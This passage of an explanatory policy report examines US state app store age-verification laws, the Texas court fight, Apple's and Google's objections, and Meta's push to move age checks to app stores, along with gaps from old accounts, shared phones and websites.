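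In the United States, state laws on app stores typically use four age ranges (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over). These ranges fit Meta's rules better than a model that only separates teenagers from adults. If Sofía's phone put her in the 13 to 15 range, Meta would know that she needed a parent's permission to loosen her settings, without seeing her exact birth date or an identity document.

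In its May post, Meta argued more broadly for such signals, saying that all youth-safety laws depend on knowing people's ages and that a central check protects privacy better than separate checks by every app. It also reported that 88% of American parents supported requiring app stores to verify age. Parents who support the general idea may still object to some of its consequences, such as having to approve each app a 17-year-old downloads.

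### US laws that require app stores to check age

By June 2026, Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama had passed app store accountability acts, which require app stores to establish users' age ranges and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how the states have since changed their laws and start dates.

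| State | Status in early December 2026 | Accounts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force while an appeal continues | New |
| Alabama | Due to start on 1 January 2027; industry group suing | New and existing |
| Utah | Main duties due to start on 6 May 2027; enforceable only through private lawsuits | New and existing |
| Louisiana | Due to start on 1 July 2027 | New |

California took a different approach in October 2025. Its Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating system providers to collect users' ages and make an age signal available, and app developers to request that signal, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Companies don't have to verify the ages they collect, so the law demands less personal information than verification would but does less to stop people from lying.

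The laws also differ on what an app must do with the signal. Mondaq's *Alabama becomes the fourth state to enact an app store accountability act* says Utah requires developers to apply any safety features or default settings they have created for the user's age range. Texas has no such requirement, so Meta could learn that a user is 15 without having to put that user in a Teen Account under that law.

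### The court fight over Texas

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to start. *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law* reported that Judge Robert Pitman compared the law to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter. The comparison reflects the law's breadth, since it covers app downloads in general, including news and book apps, while Meta's own system covers only its social networks.

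The Fifth Circuit appeals court let the law take effect in late May 2026 and gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It concluded that Pitman had probably used too strict a test, "strict scrutiny", which requires a state to show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. The court thought app downloads were commercial transactions, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Texas therefore probably needed to show only a reasonable fit between the law and its aim of protecting children.

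The bookstore comparison and the commercial one are both partly right. A 17-year-old who downloads a newspaper's app wants to read protected speech, but may also have to accept a contract that lets the company collect location data and prevents the user from suing. A law could regulate the contract without requiring a parent to approve access to the newspaper, but Texas's law combines the two.

The appeals court's order was not a final ruling, and one of the three judges agreed only with the result. The US Supreme Court declined to block the law on 6 July, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) reported that an appeals court panel had heard arguments on the main appeal by August, and that the outcome may depend on how the law classifies app stores. The court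 had apparently not ruled by early December.

The next dispute is in Alabama, where the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents Apple and Google, sued in October, arguing that the state's app store law probably violates the First Amendment (CCIA, 2026). In November, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, was still asking parents to help write the rules (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*).

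### Who should do the checking?

Apple lobbied against the Texas law before it began complying in June, according to Tech Times' *Apple App Store Use in Texas Begins Mandatory Age Verification* (2026). In a notice to developers in October 2025, Apple objected that people would have to provide sensitive personal information to download any app, even one for checking sports scores. Google had complained earlier that year that such laws would reveal which users were children even to developers who had no need to know, such as makers of weather apps.

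Apple objects partly to the number of people who would be checked. In the example of a million accounts, Meta wrongly flagged 19,000 adults, who might then have to prove their age. An app store that had to check all 950,000 adults would be checking 50 times as many. Each check might be little trouble, since the store may be able to use a payment card or other information it already has. But the store would also have to check people who have never used Instagram.

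Lawmakers have partly addressed Google's objection. Wiley reports that Texas requires developers to delete age data after using it, and Utah forbids them to use it commercially. Such rules are hard to enforce because an app store may send age ranges to thousands of developers, and some will be less careful than Meta.

Apple and Google have their own reasons to resist doing age checks, since they would have to pay for them, answer complaints and take the blame for mistakes. Meta would like to avoid all three. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Australia social media ban* that Meta ended its August update on removing under-16s by asking for a single check by the operating system or app store.

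A 2026 amendment to Louisiana's law shows how Meta could benefit from app store checks. It generally lets developers use the store's age signal instead of checking other sources, and rely on the store's record of parental consent. If a 14-year-old used a parent's old phone and the store identified the user as an adult, Meta would have less legal reason to look for evidence that the signal was wrong.

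Meta would still have some duties even with these signals, though. The signals can give a company actual knowledge that a user is a child, which may trigger privacy laws that it could otherwise say didn't apply. The US settlement also requires Meta to consider signals from Apple and Google as part of its own age checks, so it can't leave the checks entirely to them in the participating states.

Meta has a stake in moving age checks to phones or app stores, but that doesn't make its main argument wrong. If ten apps each ask a user for his driving licence, ten companies may have a copy that attackers could steal. One check by Apple would be safer, provided the apps accepted the result and stopped asking for documents. The laws would have to ensure this, or users would face Apple's check as well as the apps' own.

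### Old accounts, shared phones and websites

Like a typed birth date, an app-store signal can be wrong because somebody gave the wrong age at the start. A parent may enter a false age to avoid restrictions, or give a child an old phone without changing the adult account on it.

Texas law makes it harder to enter a false age by requiring app stores to use "commercially reasonable" checks and link a minor's account to a parent's, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. But existing Apple accounts are exempt, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026). So a 15-year-old whose account already has an adult birth date can keep it. Alabama gives stores until 1 October 2027 to check older accounts, which should close much of this gap if the law survives the lawsuit.

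Shared devices are harder to deal with. An age range describes the intended user of the phone or store account, who may not be the person holding the phone. If Sofía uses Instagram on her mother's phone, the app may receive her mother's age range instead of hers. This is not a rare problem, since more than half of Australian 8- to 12-year-olds on social media used a parent's or carer's account, according to the eSafety figures cited earlier.

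Teenagers can also avoid the app store by using Instagram's website. The state laws generally define an app store as a service for downloading apps to a mobile device, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *App store accountability acts*, and opening Instagram in a laptop's browser doesn't involve a download. If the user also has the app, Meta could apply the phone's age range to the same account on the website, but it would have no such signal for an account created and used only in a browser.

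Meta would therefore still need to estimate ages from accounts to find teenagers whose phones list the wrong age. It proposes to use its own estimates as a "backstop" and report suspected mistakes to the app store, which could correct the age range for every app the teenager uses. This could help if Sofía's phone listed her as an adult but Meta estimated from her Instagram account that she was 15.

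It could also spread Meta's mistakes. If Meta mistook Owen for a teenager and Apple accepted the correction, other apps might restrict him too, and in Texas he might need a parent's consent to download a new app. Meta hasn't explained what proof Apple would need before changing his age range, or which company would handle his appeal.
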